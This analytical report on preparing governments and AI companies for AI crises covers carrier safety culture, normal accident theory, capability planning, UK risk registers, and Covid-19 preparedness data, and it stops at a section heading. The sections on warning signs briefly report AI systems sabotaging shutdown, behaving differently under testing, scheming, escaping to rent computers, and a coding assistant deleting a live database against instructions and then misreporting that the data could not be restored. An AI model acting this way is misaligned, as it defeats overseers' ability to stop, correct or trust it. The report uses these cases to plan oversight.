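Some organisations appear to settle authority in advance and still improvise well. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command and many written procedures, yet its crew can reorganise within seconds when something goes wrong on deck. Researchers call the carrier a high-reliability organisation, meaning one that runs a hazardous operation for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than its hazards would suggest. If these researchers are right that constant preparation makes people good at improvising, governments don't have to choose between detailed preparation and adaptability.

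### On the flight deck

In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying hazardous organisations that had few accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, they looked at nuclear power stations, electricity networks, air traffic control and aircraft carriers.

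For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed the USS Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise from training off California to the South China Sea, watching flight operations and talking to people of all ranks. The ships often ran on formal orders and salutes, as the researchers had expected, but flight operations worked differently because events on deck could happen too fast for anyone to consult a superior. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt flights on seeing a danger. Sailors faced no penalty for halting flights by mistake, and were often praised publicly when they were right.

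Officers on the ship planned the next day's flights mostly by arguing with each other, and asked a superior to decide only when they deadlocked, which was rare. One senior officer said the ship had several ways of organising itself on top of the formal hierarchy, and used different ones at different times depending on the task. As the pace rose, authority shifted from the most senior people towards those who knew most about the problem.

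The crew could work this way because they trained all the time. Nearly everyone aboard was replaced within about 40 months, so almost all of them were teaching someone while learning a job themselves. The manuals listed actions that had once ended badly but had little on how to make the whole ship run smoothly. People learned that at sea, over weeks of practice that began with single aircraft and built up to a crowded deck. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks rise.

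Aircraft carrier crews also checked each other's work. Before each landing, they set the four engines that control the cables that stop the aircraft, while as many as a dozen people elsewhere on the ship might be listening in. By April 1987 the Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years.

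### Five principles and an escaped fire

In *Managing the Unexpected* (2007), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this research into five principles for other organisations to follow, each of which can be seen on the carriers.

| Principle | What it asks of people | On the carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a small lapse as a possible sign of larger trouble | Experienced crew listen for anything that departs from the routine |
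| Reluctance to simplify | Look for what is different about a familiar-looking case | New officers and long-serving petty officers challenge each other over standard procedures |
| Sensitivity to operations | Know what is happening on the front line now | People across the ship confirm the details of each landing over several channels |
| Commitment to resilience | Keep errors small and keep working despite them | Most officers can take over several jobs besides their own |
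| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most about the problem decide | Decisions move around the ship to the person with the relevant knowledge |

Their main example of failure is a controlled burn that a crew lit in New Mexico in May 2000 to clear 300 acres of fuel that could feed a larger fire. The burn proved hard to control, and at three in the morning the crew's leader asked for 20 fresh firefighters. The dispatcher had no authority to approve this and said a supervisor would arrive at seven. On the next call, the dispatcher asked whether the crew were declaring an escaped fire. They weren't, because they wanted the extra people to keep the fire from escaping.

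The land managers believed their plan already entitled them to reinforcements, but the dispatch office read the same policy as releasing reinforcements only after the fire had escaped. Help arrived at eleven, the fire escaped at one in the afternoon, and two days later strong winds drove it towards Los Alamos. It destroyed 235 homes and did about $1 billion of damage.

Both sides had prepared, but nobody had compared what they thought the plan meant. Mengesha's registry of planned responses is supposed to catch that kind of mismatch. The plan also rated the burn's difficulty too low because the crew's leader had used a scale that somebody had posted online by mistake, and only an outside check was likely to find that error. We can't be sure that a crew arriving earlier would have held the fire in those winds, but the case suggests giving a duty officer the power to send help on a weak warning.

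### Are some accidents normal?

Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose idea of normal accidents Jackson applies to AI agents, was much more pessimistic. After the accident at Three Mile Island, he concluded that such accidents were unavoidable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, leaving little time to stop or change course.

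At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the control room's instruments gave partly contradictory readings. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operators had trained for the anomalies they expected, but not for that combination. Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, because each one adds connections to the system and may tempt people to take more risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, managers took comfort from a second seal behind the first, but the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail.

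Perrow also doubted that any organisation could manage both the judgement by people on the spot that complexity requires and the central control and immediate obedience that tight coupling requires. The carrier researchers answered that authority can move back and forth if everyone has practised the change. They accepted that normal accident theory fitted both the logic and the record of most hazardous organisations, but thought they had found a few exceptions.

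Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases took place during the Cuban missile crisis, when a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive out to stop them. Sagan sided mainly with Perrow. He also stressed that political pressure and bureaucratic interests shape how military units behave, so people may have reasons to hide a near-miss.

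It is hard to say which side won the debate. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's near-misses can be read as evidence of luck or of robust defences. Weick and Sutcliffe reply that a high-reliability organisation makes errors but isn't disabled by them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the debate, because it lets them count nearly any accident that stopped short of disaster as a success.

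### Reliability is not safety

Leveson and colleagues, who approach accidents as engineers, think both sides confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it is likely to do what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce what its owners ordered while poisoning the neighbours. An AI agent that always completes its task, even if it has to break into another company's computers, would also be reliable but unsafe.

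Accidents can happen even when every part works. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and sent brief false signals, as engineers knew legs of that kind would. The software followed its specification and treated the signals as a landing, so it switched off the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. Checking each component more carefully wouldn't have helped, because nobody had considered how the legs and the software would interact. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends a method from this school, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, for AI risks that arise in a similar way.

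Perrow's theory also makes some poor predictions. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners had a very low accident rate. Mining, which he rated as less complex, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some industries' complexity partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues reply that complexity and coupling belong to particular designs, and that engineers can often change them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the compatible point that applying Perrow's theory to an AI deployment requires describing the interactions in it.

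On this view, the apparent exceptions to Perrow's theory are also weaker counterexamples. Air traffic control is loosely coupled because controllers work with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft, which leave time to correct a mistake before it causes harm. Its reliability therefore doesn't refute Perrow, whose conditions for accidents include tight coupling.

The sailor's power to halt a landing is also limited. Sailors may use it only to make the ship safer with respect to that hazard, and a carrier usually has little traffic around it. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A decision that is safe for one crew may endanger others when nobody on the spot can see the whole system.

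The most damaging objection is that the researchers picked organisations with good safety records and described their habits without showing that organisations with bad records lacked them. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same school, acknowledges that the original studies covered units that may not represent the larger organisations they belong to. Studying the flight deck, for instance, reveals little about how well the Navy feeds 6,000 people or navigates.

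Weick and Sutcliffe argue that the lessons of high-reliability organisations should transfer to others, because every organisation has expectations, takes precautions and misses small warning signs. I think this is a reason to try the practices, but it isn't evidence that they reduce accidents elsewhere.

They can also point out that carriers were never as settled as the critics suggest, because crews had to relearn their work for jet aircraft and angled decks, mostly on the job. Leveson and colleagues reply that such changes came slowly, over about 75 years.

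### Testing the comparison with AI

Two early papers, both from 2018, applied the dispute to AI. Thomas Dietterich argued that high-stakes AI systems need a high-reliability organisation of people around them, and Matthijs Maas expected AI to be prone to normal accidents. More recent work on AI companies gives mixed evidence on whether they could work like an aircraft carrier.

In their 1991 account of the Berkeley findings, La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. AI developers don't have this, and they replace their models before anyone has studied them for long. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating AI as wholly new, because engineers have long dealt with software whose parts interact in unexpected ways. The paper is right that older safety methods apply,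 but they work better when people understand the parts, and government responders would usually know even less about a model than its developer.

High-reliability organisations get frequent practice. An aircraft carrier's crew may set the engines that stop landing planes up to a thousand times on a busy day. AI developers get a lot of practice with small agent failures, but very little with stolen weights or an escaped model. Government cyber teams respond to real attacks constantly, while an AI emergency office might wait years for its first large incident.

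A clean record therefore means much less for an AI company. If each new model release carried an independent 5% risk of disaster, a company would still have about a 36% chance of getting through 20 releases without a disaster (0.95^20). Barkett and colleagues warn that developers treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the high-reliability principles to ask researchers for positive evidence that a danger is absent.

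High-reliability organisations have long experience of error. Accidents and other causes destroyed 776 US naval aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Navy figures cited by Flight Safety Australia. These are totals, not rates, but they suggest how much the Navy had to learn. None of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old, and nobody would want them to learn through losses on that scale. They could instead learn from each other's near-misses, as American pilots do through an anonymous, no-fault reporting system.

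**Isolation from competition.** In peacetime a captain can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, but in war the mission comes first and the crew has to accept more risk. AI companies are closer to the wartime case, because they compete with each other and their governments treat AI as a contest between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues argue that this pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to delay a release, as happened at NASA before the Challenger launch.

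Their evidence has the opposite bias to that of the carrier studies. They chose three disasters, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and acknowledge that these cases can't show how often such pressures end in failure. The comparison is a good reason to look for the same pattern at AI companies, but it doesn't prove that a disaster is coming.

**External oversight.** American aviation has an accident investigator independent of both the industry and its regulator, but Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, and outsiders struggle to check those tests because most of the expertise is inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors also judge a company's safety culture, on a scale from "pathological", where people deny problems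 and blame each other, to high-reliability.

AI companies have not yet published much about their risk culture that could be audited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' published policies, and eight companies got 10% or less for risk culture. Commitments to letting staff speak up varied widely, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 arguably made the strongest. A company's actual behaviour may be better or worse than its documents suggest.

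### What AI developers and governments could copy

The easiest practice to copy is the sailor's power to stop operations. An AI company could let any engineer pause a training run or cut an agent's network access, without permission and without punishment for a false alarm. This makes sense where stopping is nearly always the safer choice. But switching off a data centre may endanger customers the engineer can't see, just as breaking off a landing at a busy airport may endanger other aircraft. Whoever makes that decision needs a view of the whole system and established authority to act.

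Kroll and colleagues stress that letting people raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't genuine. A safety team that can object to a release but never delay it may have similarly little effect.

Reporting without blame should also transfer to AI companies. A commenter in the forum discussion *high reliability orgs and ai companies* agrees but expects most practices from aviation and medicine to fail in AI research, because checklists suit work that people already understand well. That seems right for research but too pessimistic for emergencies. A company that doesn't know why its model escaped can still have written steps for revoking the model's passwords, saving the logs and reaching the cloud provider, and it can practise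 them on every minor incident.

Keeping backup staff is harder to copy because it costs money. Carrier officers can cover for each other because the Navy pays for them to learn several jobs. Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If a company has only two people who can examine a misbehaving model, an emergency lasting several days will exhaust them.

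Governments could copy carrier crews by starting with simple drills and building up to difficult ones, with cyber teams, cloud providers and AI companies taking part together. They could also let duty officers send experts before anyone has declared an emergency, which the dispatcher in New Mexico could not do. Laws can create an independent investigator and protect people who report near-misses. Stable technology and decades of practice are much harder to provide, and without them a government has less reason to trust that its responders will improvise as well as a carrier's crew.

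## Can AI crises be foreseen well enough to prepare for?

Preparation helps only if some of it fits the crisis that arrives. Wildavsky doubted that it often would, because people can imagine far more dangers than ever occur. Mengesha and colleagues largely agree that AI crises are unpredictable, but they still want governments to prepare. In their view, even the most probable scenario is unlikely to unfold as predicted, so a capability designed only for that scenario would probably not fit the real crisis. A government can still identify the capabilities it would need in many different scenarios and build those.

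People can be fairly confident that some AI crisis is coming while having little idea which one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if current trends continue. Their examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The risks are certainly not independent, so the real figure could be much lower. Being fairly confident of some crisis is enough to justify an emergency team, but not enough to plan its response hour by hour.

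### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on how likely different outcomes are, or even on which outcomes are possible. Engineers planning for river floods have decades of water-level records. Mengesha and colleagues point out that forecasts of when AI will reach major milestones, by contrast, differ by orders of magnitude. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of possible futures written for British policymakers, more data can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems a little too strong, because the agent incidents of 2026 did teach people something about how escapes happen, but such lessons may come after a government has had to decide.

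Governments usually "predict, then act". Officials list the risks, estimate how likely and how damaging each one is, and prepare for those that rank highest. This works badly when the estimates are wrong or the crisis differs from the one they planned for. British planners, for example, had prepared for an influenza pandemic when Covid-19 arrived.

The alternative is to "monitor and adapt". Officials choose measures that would do reasonably well in many futures, agree on signs to watch for, and revise the plan when those signs appear. American defence planners, financial supervisors and Dutch flood planners use versions of this approach. For AI, a government might arrange night-time contacts at cloud providers now, and expand its response team only if AI agents escape more often.

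Monitoring and adapting still require some prediction, because somebody has to choose which futures to consider and judge whether a measure would work in them. But it is easier to judge whether a list of contacts would help than to predict the year a model will escape.

### From scenarios to capabilities

In capability-based planning, planners write a varied set of scenarios, list what a government might have to do, and rate each capability in each scenario. Mengesha and colleagues did this for loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the concentration of power through AI.

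The team chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. For each threat, it picked three questions, each with two possible answers. For cyberattacks, these were whether somebody intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have the capability, and whether the AI system acts on its own or a person approves the decisive step. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination. If several fitted the same one, it took the most severe.

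A capability is a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "computing power". For the runaway model, that would mean cutting off the rented machines. The full list has 65 such pairs and five criteria for rating them.

| Criterion | Question | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government field it in time without specific preparation? | Yes or no |
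| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How far would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible), 2 (partial), 3 (major) |
| Externalities | How much would using it cost other people? | 1 (low), 2 (significant), 3 (severe) |

A capability either passes or fails each of the first three, and is rated by degree on the other two. "Deployable" is easy to misread, because a "no" is a reason to build the capability in advance.

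A government then applies a decision rule that reflects its priorities. Under the no-regret rule, a capability counts in every scenario where it is applicable, has an effectiveness of at least 2 and has externalities of at most 2. A government could instead require an effectiveness of 3 if it wants only measures capable of stopping a crisis, or accept only externalities of 1 if it worries about harming bystanders. It could also count only capabilities that have no substitute, either in all scenarios or just in those that threaten human existence.

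### A small example

The ratings in this matrix are invented. E stands for effectiveness and X for externalities, and a dash means that the capability isn't applicable.

| Capability | Runaway model | Cyberattack on hospitals | Engineered pathogen | Faulty AI in the power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring agencies and companies together under one lead | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 |
| Examine the AI model | E2, X1 | E1, X1 | – | E2, X1 |
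| Shut down data centres | E3, X2 | E1, X3 | – | E3, X3 |

Coordination meets the no-regret rule in all four scenarios, which makes it the no-regret measure. Examining the model meets the rule in two scenarios, and shutting down data centres meets it in one. A shutdown would also end the grid failure, but it fails the rule there because it would severely harm other customers.

If the government wants only decisive measures, with an effectiveness of 3 and externalities of at most 2, the ranking changes. Shutting down data centres meets that standard in one of the four crises, and the other two measures don't meet it in any. In this example, coordination would help in all four crises but wouldn't end any of them.

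The matrix doesn't yet show what to build beforehand. Suppose officials could arrange coordination from scratch during an outbreak, which unfolds over weeks, but not in the other three cases. Coordination would then fail the "deployable" gate in those three cases, so the government should set it up now. If it passed in all four, the government could safely wait.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every decision rule, so a government could start on them before its ministers had agreed how much risk to accept.

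The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems counted in 32%, more than any other capability. The invented matrix showed the same reversal. This is an important qualification to the case for coordination, because a lead agency with excellent contacts still needs someone who can shut the AI systems down.

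Loss of control scenarios most often required capabilities that a government couldn't field without preparation. This was true of 62% of the capability and scenario pairs for loss of control, compared with 57% for the concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The scenarios within each threat varied about as much as the threats did from each other, so "loss of control" may be too broad a category to plan for.

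Some loss-of-control scenarios need 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 28% of the time (0.9^12). Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with some of the capabilities may effectively have none. That is probably too pessimistic, because a yes-or-no rating can't represent a response that fails to recapture every copy of a model but keeps most of them away from hospitals and power stations.

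### How far ratings count as evidence

These ratings are organised opinion, since nobody observed a government trying to contain a runaway model. The people who rated the capabilities had also put together the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of what would be effective or deployable are informed guesses where governments have never acted, and they don't claim that their scenarios are representative.

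Some of the findings may also follow from the team's rules. When two scenarios were similar, the team chose the more severe one, which probably raised the number of capabilities each scenario seemed to need. When rating a capability, the raters assumed that any earlier capability it depends on was missing, which would tend to make improvisation look harder. Coordination will also pass any rule that requires only partial effectiveness, because it applies to almost any crisis and rarely hurts anybody.

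A larger panel could show whether other experts agree, but it would take a lot of work. The paper gives the number of scenarios in its library as both 28 and 29, so each rater would have to assess at least 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations. The team tried using language models as raters, but warns that someone must check them against human experts before relying on them. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a capability works, because experts can share a mistake. Exercises and real incidents are better tests of that.

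The method also assumes a generally competent government, without checking what any particular country has in place, and it doesn't specify what should trigger government action. For now, the pilot is useful for finding questions but only weakly supports any particular ranking. Its advice to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis hardly depends on the ratings, because that step takes so little effort.

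### When the list of scenarios misleads

Unweighted scenarios all count equally, so whoever writes the list has a large influence on the result. If the planners in the invented example replaced the cyberattack and the pathogen with two more runaway models, examining the model would count in all four scenarios instead of two, and shutting down data centres would count in three instead of one, even though nothing about the world had changed.

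After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security derived its list of national capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them terrorist attacks. According to *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the department did not rank the scenarios by risk, because it intended them only for identifying capabilities.

Mengesha and colleagues cite this as a case in which a biased list of scenarios skewed the resulting capabilities. But GAO's auditors found that 30 of the 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue, applied to terrorist attacks and to natural or accidental disasters alike. The differences were mostly in prevention, because intelligence work can stop a terrorist attack but not a hurricane. This suggests that response capabilities remain fairly useful even when the scenarios are poorly chosen. The auditors examined only the capabilities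 already identified, though, so they could easily have overlooked any that a wider set of disasters would have added.

Most federal grants to first responders were for terrorism preparedness, and officials in the ten states that GAO visited complained that this focus was too narrow. They looked for equipment and training that they could also use in more common emergencies. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), published just after Hurricane Katrina, reports that the department agreed only that year to shift its focus towards all hazards. It is hard to say how much this affected the response to Katrina.

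The scenarios then stayed in use long after the threats had changed. Tyszkiewicz, McCleskey and Miller, who studied how to keep them relevant, suggest that choosing a credible set may be a "wicked problem", one with no objectively correct solution. If so, planners can't remove the bias, but they can publish their reasons for choosing each scenario and replace old ones on a fixed schedule.

### Britain's floor and horizon

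The UK ranks risks in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, a department describes a reasonable worst case and estimates how likely it is within a set period. Mengesha and colleagues say the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, gives the horizon for assessing risks as two to five years. Its earlier *Risk assessment methodology* used two years for malicious risks and five for accidents and natural hazards. It isn't obvious which would apply to an AI model that escaped its developer's control, since the developer might consider this an accident and everyone else an attack.

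A short horizon can hide a growing risk. Suppose an AI crisis has a 0.05% chance of happening in each of the next three years and a 5% chance in each year after that. Over two years the chance is about 0.1%, which would fall in the 2023 register's lowest likelihood band (under 0.2%, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*). Over ten years it is about 30%. If preparations take four years, officials who wait for the risk to rise in the rankings will start too late.

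The floor of 1 in 100,000 a year is about 0.005% over five years. Experts estimate a 10% likelihood for many AI risks, which is 2,000 times higher, so the floor would not exclude them. The Strategist's opinion piece *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* uses the British assessment as a benchmark and finds loss of control of AI comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences. A ranking by likelihood could therefore put AI near the top. The bigger obstacles are that officials need a likelihood they are willing to defend, and that Britain treats AI as a long-term trend, which keeps it out of the ranking of acute emergencies.

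The register still prepares Britain for some AI crises without mentioning AI. It focuses on consequences that different causes share, and a water company without working computers has much the same problem whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the July 2026 edition added cyberattacks on water, police systems and digital infrastructure, along with a mass IT outage. An AI model that secretly rents computers would not fit any of these entries until it caused damage.

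Britain's second process, the National Capabilities Assessment, tests whether the government can respond. In 2026 it covered 23 response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues consider it the only current British route to preparing for acute AI crises, but no department is responsible for working out which capabilities such crises would require.

### Five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science identifies six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how far it displaces workers, and how well countries cooperate. It combines these in different ways to produce five scenarios, without estimating any likelihoods.

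| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Defences generally keep up with attackers |
| Open Frontier | The same, but many companies and countries have leading models | Attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Shared international standards prevent most severe harm |
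| Transformation Economy | The same, with people out of the loop for most tasks | Systems are generally safe, but economic disruption is severe |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems with hidden goals have significant control over critical services |

Officials can use these futures to test a plan. A power to order one developer to shut down its model might work well in Augmented Growth. In Open Frontier it would achieve much less, because anyone could run a similar model from downloadable weights. In Take-Off the United States controls access to the best systems, so a British order might depend on US cooperation. Shutting down systems that already run critical services could also be dangerous.

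The futures leave out anything the UK government might do, so that departments can test their own policies against them. They therefore don't show which agency would act in a crisis or what powers it would need. They also describe few specific emergencies. The register does list specific emergencies, most of them familiar. When Mengesha and colleagues compared their own crises with the five futures, each crisis fitted at least two, though most did not fit the future called Slow Burn.

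The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023, published it in 2025 and already had to replace it in June 2026. According to the evaluator METR, the software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Yet the office kept its original list of uncertainties almost unchanged. The main change was to separate job losses from adoption. The list lasted much better than the scenarios, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor AI developments and adapt.

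### Warning signs

Monitoring requires a list of things to watch for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that American intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to look for preparations for an attack. In this method, an indicator is a behaviour that could signal trouble, such as an AI system acquiring resources without permission, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

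Some of the seven proposed indicators should be much easier to observe than others. Unauthorised resource acquisition leaves traces outside the model, such as unexpected network connections, and the runaway model would leave them as soon as it rented a machine. Self-preservation can be visible too. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and clearer instructions made this less common in some models. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong objective in training, may appear only when somebody uses the system in a new setting. Staff can spot drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour, if they keep comparing the system's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

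Scheming, deception and manipulation are harder to catch, because a system that does them well would look normal. Some models already behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring after release as well as tests before it.

Their scale of warning levels runs from 0 to 5. Level 0 means no indications anywhere, level 1 means indications only in research, level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means consistent patterns across several uses. At level 4, incidents are widespread, with concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. They take no position on the current level.

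Officials would find it hard to agree on an incident's level. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. The incident was isolated, which suggests level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three indicators in it, and their signs of level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm. It is also unclear whether the assistant was hiding its mistake or making another one. Officials could argue about this for days, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems involved may already be in use at scale.

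Indicators are most useful for problems that build up gradually, which is how the institute's working group expects loss of control to emerge. They can't warn of a danger nobody has thought to list, and they may come too late if an AI system acts faster than people can respond. These seven also describe how AI systems behave, so they wouldn't reveal a thief copying model weights or a person using an obedient model to design a pathogen. Those threats need their own warning signs, such as suspicious DNA orders.

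False alarms are another difficulty when crises are rare. Suppose a crisis follows 1 month in 100, and an indicator gives a warning in 90% of the months that precede a crisis and in 5% of the others. Only about 15% of its warnings would be followed by a crisis (0.009 ÷ 0.0585). Shutting down data centres at every warning would be absurd, but calling the AI company and putting a specialist on standby would be sensible if somebody had arranged for both beforehand.

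## Do plans made in advance work? The record from disasters, pandemics and cyberattacks

A specialist on standby is worth paying for only if the arrangement works in an emergency. No government has yet tested its plan in a large AI crisis, so the evidence has to come from past emergencies of other kinds. Covid-19 offers the largest sample, because nearly every country faced the same virus within a few months but had prepared differently. The other cases are single events that investigators reconstructed afterwards. Their accounts show in detail how a plan helped or failed, but not what would have happened without it.

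The best-known figures on the value of preparing mostly concern physical protection rather than response planning. The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit, estimated in 2019 that each dollar of federal mitigation grants saves six. Those grants pay for measures such as raising houses above flood level, which protect people even if nobody makes a good decision during the flood. The AI counterpart is a power station with a shutdown that no software can override. The US Chamber of Commerce's 2024 figure of $13 combines physical protection with preparedness. Neither estimate shows whether a response plan or a duty officer would repay the cost.

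### Covid-19 and the preparedness rankings

The Global Health Security Index scores countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. In 2019 it ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then suffered badly from Covid-19, and early studies found more reported deaths in countries with higher scores. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that better-prepared countries record infections and deaths more completely, which explains part of that pattern. These countries also tend to be richer and have more old people, whom the virus kills far more often.

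Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tried to remove such distortions for 177 countries. They estimated infections per person and the share of infected people who died, up to September 2021, and adjusted both for differences such as age, income, altitude and season. Neither the index nor its components had a meaningful association with either outcome. Higher trust, however, was meaningfully associated with fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising people's trust in each other to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40% of infections. But the study wasn't designed to identify causes, and its adjustments left about 61% of the variation in infection rates unexplained.

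A year later, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion using data from 183 countries. It counted excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which depend less on whether doctors diagnosed Covid-19. The study divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if each age group had died of the virus at American rates. Higher scores went with slightly more deaths before this adjustment for age (a correlation of 0.11), but with fewer after it (−0.39). Holding income constant, a country that scored 10 points higher had a ratio about 0.42 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79.

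The two studies differ partly because they measured different outcomes, and a country can have many infections and few deaths, or the reverse. They also handled income differently. Bollyky and colleagues removed its influence from the outcomes before looking at preparedness, while Ledesma and colleagues put income and preparedness into the same calculation. The choice matters because rich countries have both better plans and better hospitals, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Bollyky and some colleagues from the first study argued in 2024 that such assessments must account properly for national income.

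The choice of death estimates matters even more. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their figures with estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, the association disappeared. They point out that those estimates rely more heavily on reported deaths, which poorly prepared countries undercount. That may be the right explanation, but the result is fragile because it depends on which estimate of uncounted deaths one accepts. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

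Later work suggests the index is useful but rather crude. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, describes their study, which analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other places and adjusted for income and corruption. For a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher was associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. Among islands, the score made no difference. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because they could close their borders.

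Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of the guesswork by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores again had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the association weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the index mainly reflects how developed a country's institutions are. That is plausible, but splitting 59 countries leaves groups so small that the analysis could easily miss a real effect.

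Of the five studies, Headley, Kim and Tozan's *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (2025) has the design best suited to finding a cause, because it compares changes over time instead of levels. It covers childhood vaccination in 191 countries. From 2015–19 to 2020–22, average coverage fell by about 0.4 percentage points in countries that scored 57 or more, and by about 3.3 points in the rest. After adjusting for region and income group, Headley, Kim and Tozan credit high scores with preventing a fall of 0.9 points a year. But they chose the dividing line of 57 by trying one score after another until a protective effect appeared, so the result is weaker than it looks. The study also measures how well countries kept up routine vaccination, not how well they controlled the pandemic.

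### What the index can show about plans

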